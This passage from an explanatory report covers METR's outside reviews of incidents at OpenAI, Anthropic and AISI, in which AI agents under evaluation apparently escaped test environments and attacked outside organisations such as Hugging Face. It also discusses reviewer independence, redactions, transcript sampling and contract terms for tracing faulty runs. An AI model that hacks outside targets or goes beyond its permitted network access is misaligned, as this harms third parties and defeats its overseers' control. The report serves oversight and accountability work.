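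### What METR reviews

An evaluator that investigates its own incident is judging its own decisions, which is why all three organisations turned to METR. By late 2026, METR had published its findings on only one of the three cases, the attack on Hugging Face.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of the report. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted it. The reviewers could read what the agents had done, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so they couldn't run it to replay its decisions, as Anthropic did with its own models.

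METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks and covers all four incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents happened, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but under the announced terms both sides must agree to an extension, so Anthropic could refuse one. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November.

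AISI was still working out the scope of its review with METR when it published in August. An outside reviewer could be especially useful in AISI's case because its record is weaker than Anthropic's. AISI received only summaries of the models' reasoning, which the developers' systems prepared, and Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI cautioned that these may be less faithful than the original. A reviewer with access to the developers' records could compare the summaries with the original reasoning.

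METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerns how fast the company's models are improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. No findings from METR's reviews of Anthropic's incidents or AISI's are publicly known.

### How independent is the reviewer?

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering. A company that dislikes METR's findings could make its next project much harder by withdrawing this access. There is no sign that this has influenced a published conclusion, but readers would have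 trouble detecting such an influence because it would probably lead METR to leave a question uninvestigated.

Redactions are a more visible problem. In the November report, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could explain its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions, but accepted that the redactions make its work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. METR may be free to reach its own conclusions, but readers still have to take part of its reasoning on trust.

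That argument for secrecy is weaker for an incident review. Protecting victims' data and unrepaired flaws is a good reason to redact, but sparing a company embarrassment is not, and readers can't tell which reason is behind a redaction. The reviewer and the company could publish the permitted reasons before the work starts, and the reviewer could then label each redaction with its reason. METR's statement about OpenAI's redactions already does part of this.

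In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems that its employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Security specialists disagreed about how much this would achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it "the best news I've seen all week". Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said it was better than nothing but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", pointing out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

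Krell is right about the volume. If METR read 300 transcripts, chosen at random from the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed in Anthropic's wider search, and found nothing wrong, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% contained an incident. Almost 92,000 transcripts could still contain one, and reading more would lower that limit only slowly. A small team could learn more by testing the search. It could take transcripts of the known incidents, change the names and other obvious details, mix them with ordinary transcripts and count how many of the altered ones the search finds.

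Evaluators have security incidents of their own. METR (2026) disclosed the theft of one of its API keys, the codes that give a program access to a company's models. METR alerted the AI company concerned and found that the breach was limited to that key. Calif, an outside security consultant, checked METR's findings and independently assessed the damage. METR then tightened its rules on keeping credentials on outside devices and added alerts for unusual spending. The incident was much less serious than an attack on a stranger, but METR took the steps it would presumably recommend to others, first telling the affected company and then having someone else check its work.

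### Tracing past runs

An evaluator can only notify people about the runs it can find. After someone finds a fault in one client's test, other clients need to know whether their runs used the same faulty environment. A column in SC Media proposes three contract terms to make this possible.

The first term would require a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the actual network access, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether the client shared the environment with others, and where the evidence is stored. The second would require the evaluator to notify a client of any serious fault in an environment used for the client's runs, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The notice would identify the affected runs, the control that failed, any activity on outside networks, and the evidence still missing. The third would give clients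 the right to have their past runs checked against the faulty configuration and to receive the result.

Irregular's case illustrates why clients would want this. Two days after Anthropic notified it, Irregular told OpenAI about a break-in during one of OpenAI's tests, so it could evidently trace at least some runs quickly. But Google did not disclose its three break-ins, which dated from May, until 18 September. It isn't publicly known when Irregular told Google, or whether their contract required it to. Large developers can demand answers from a supplier they work with closely. The column argues that a contractual right would give smaller clients direct answers too.

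These terms would require some storage and administration, and evaluators might resist admitting to every client that an environment was faulty. The column limits the duty to serious faults in systems that the client's runs used, which seems a fair compromise.

The record has to show what the network actually allowed, so the evaluator would have to test the connection at the start of each run and save the result. In Irregular's case, a record of the intended settings would have listed every affected run as offline. With saved test results, Anthropic might have found its January incident in July.

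The organisations that the agents attacked have no contract with the evaluator, so they could not use any of these rights. A client could add a term for their benefit, requiring the evaluator to search affected runs for contact with outsiders and to warn those outsiders within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. Without such a term, the evaluator could meet its obligations by telling only its clients, and each client might assume that someone else had warned the victim.
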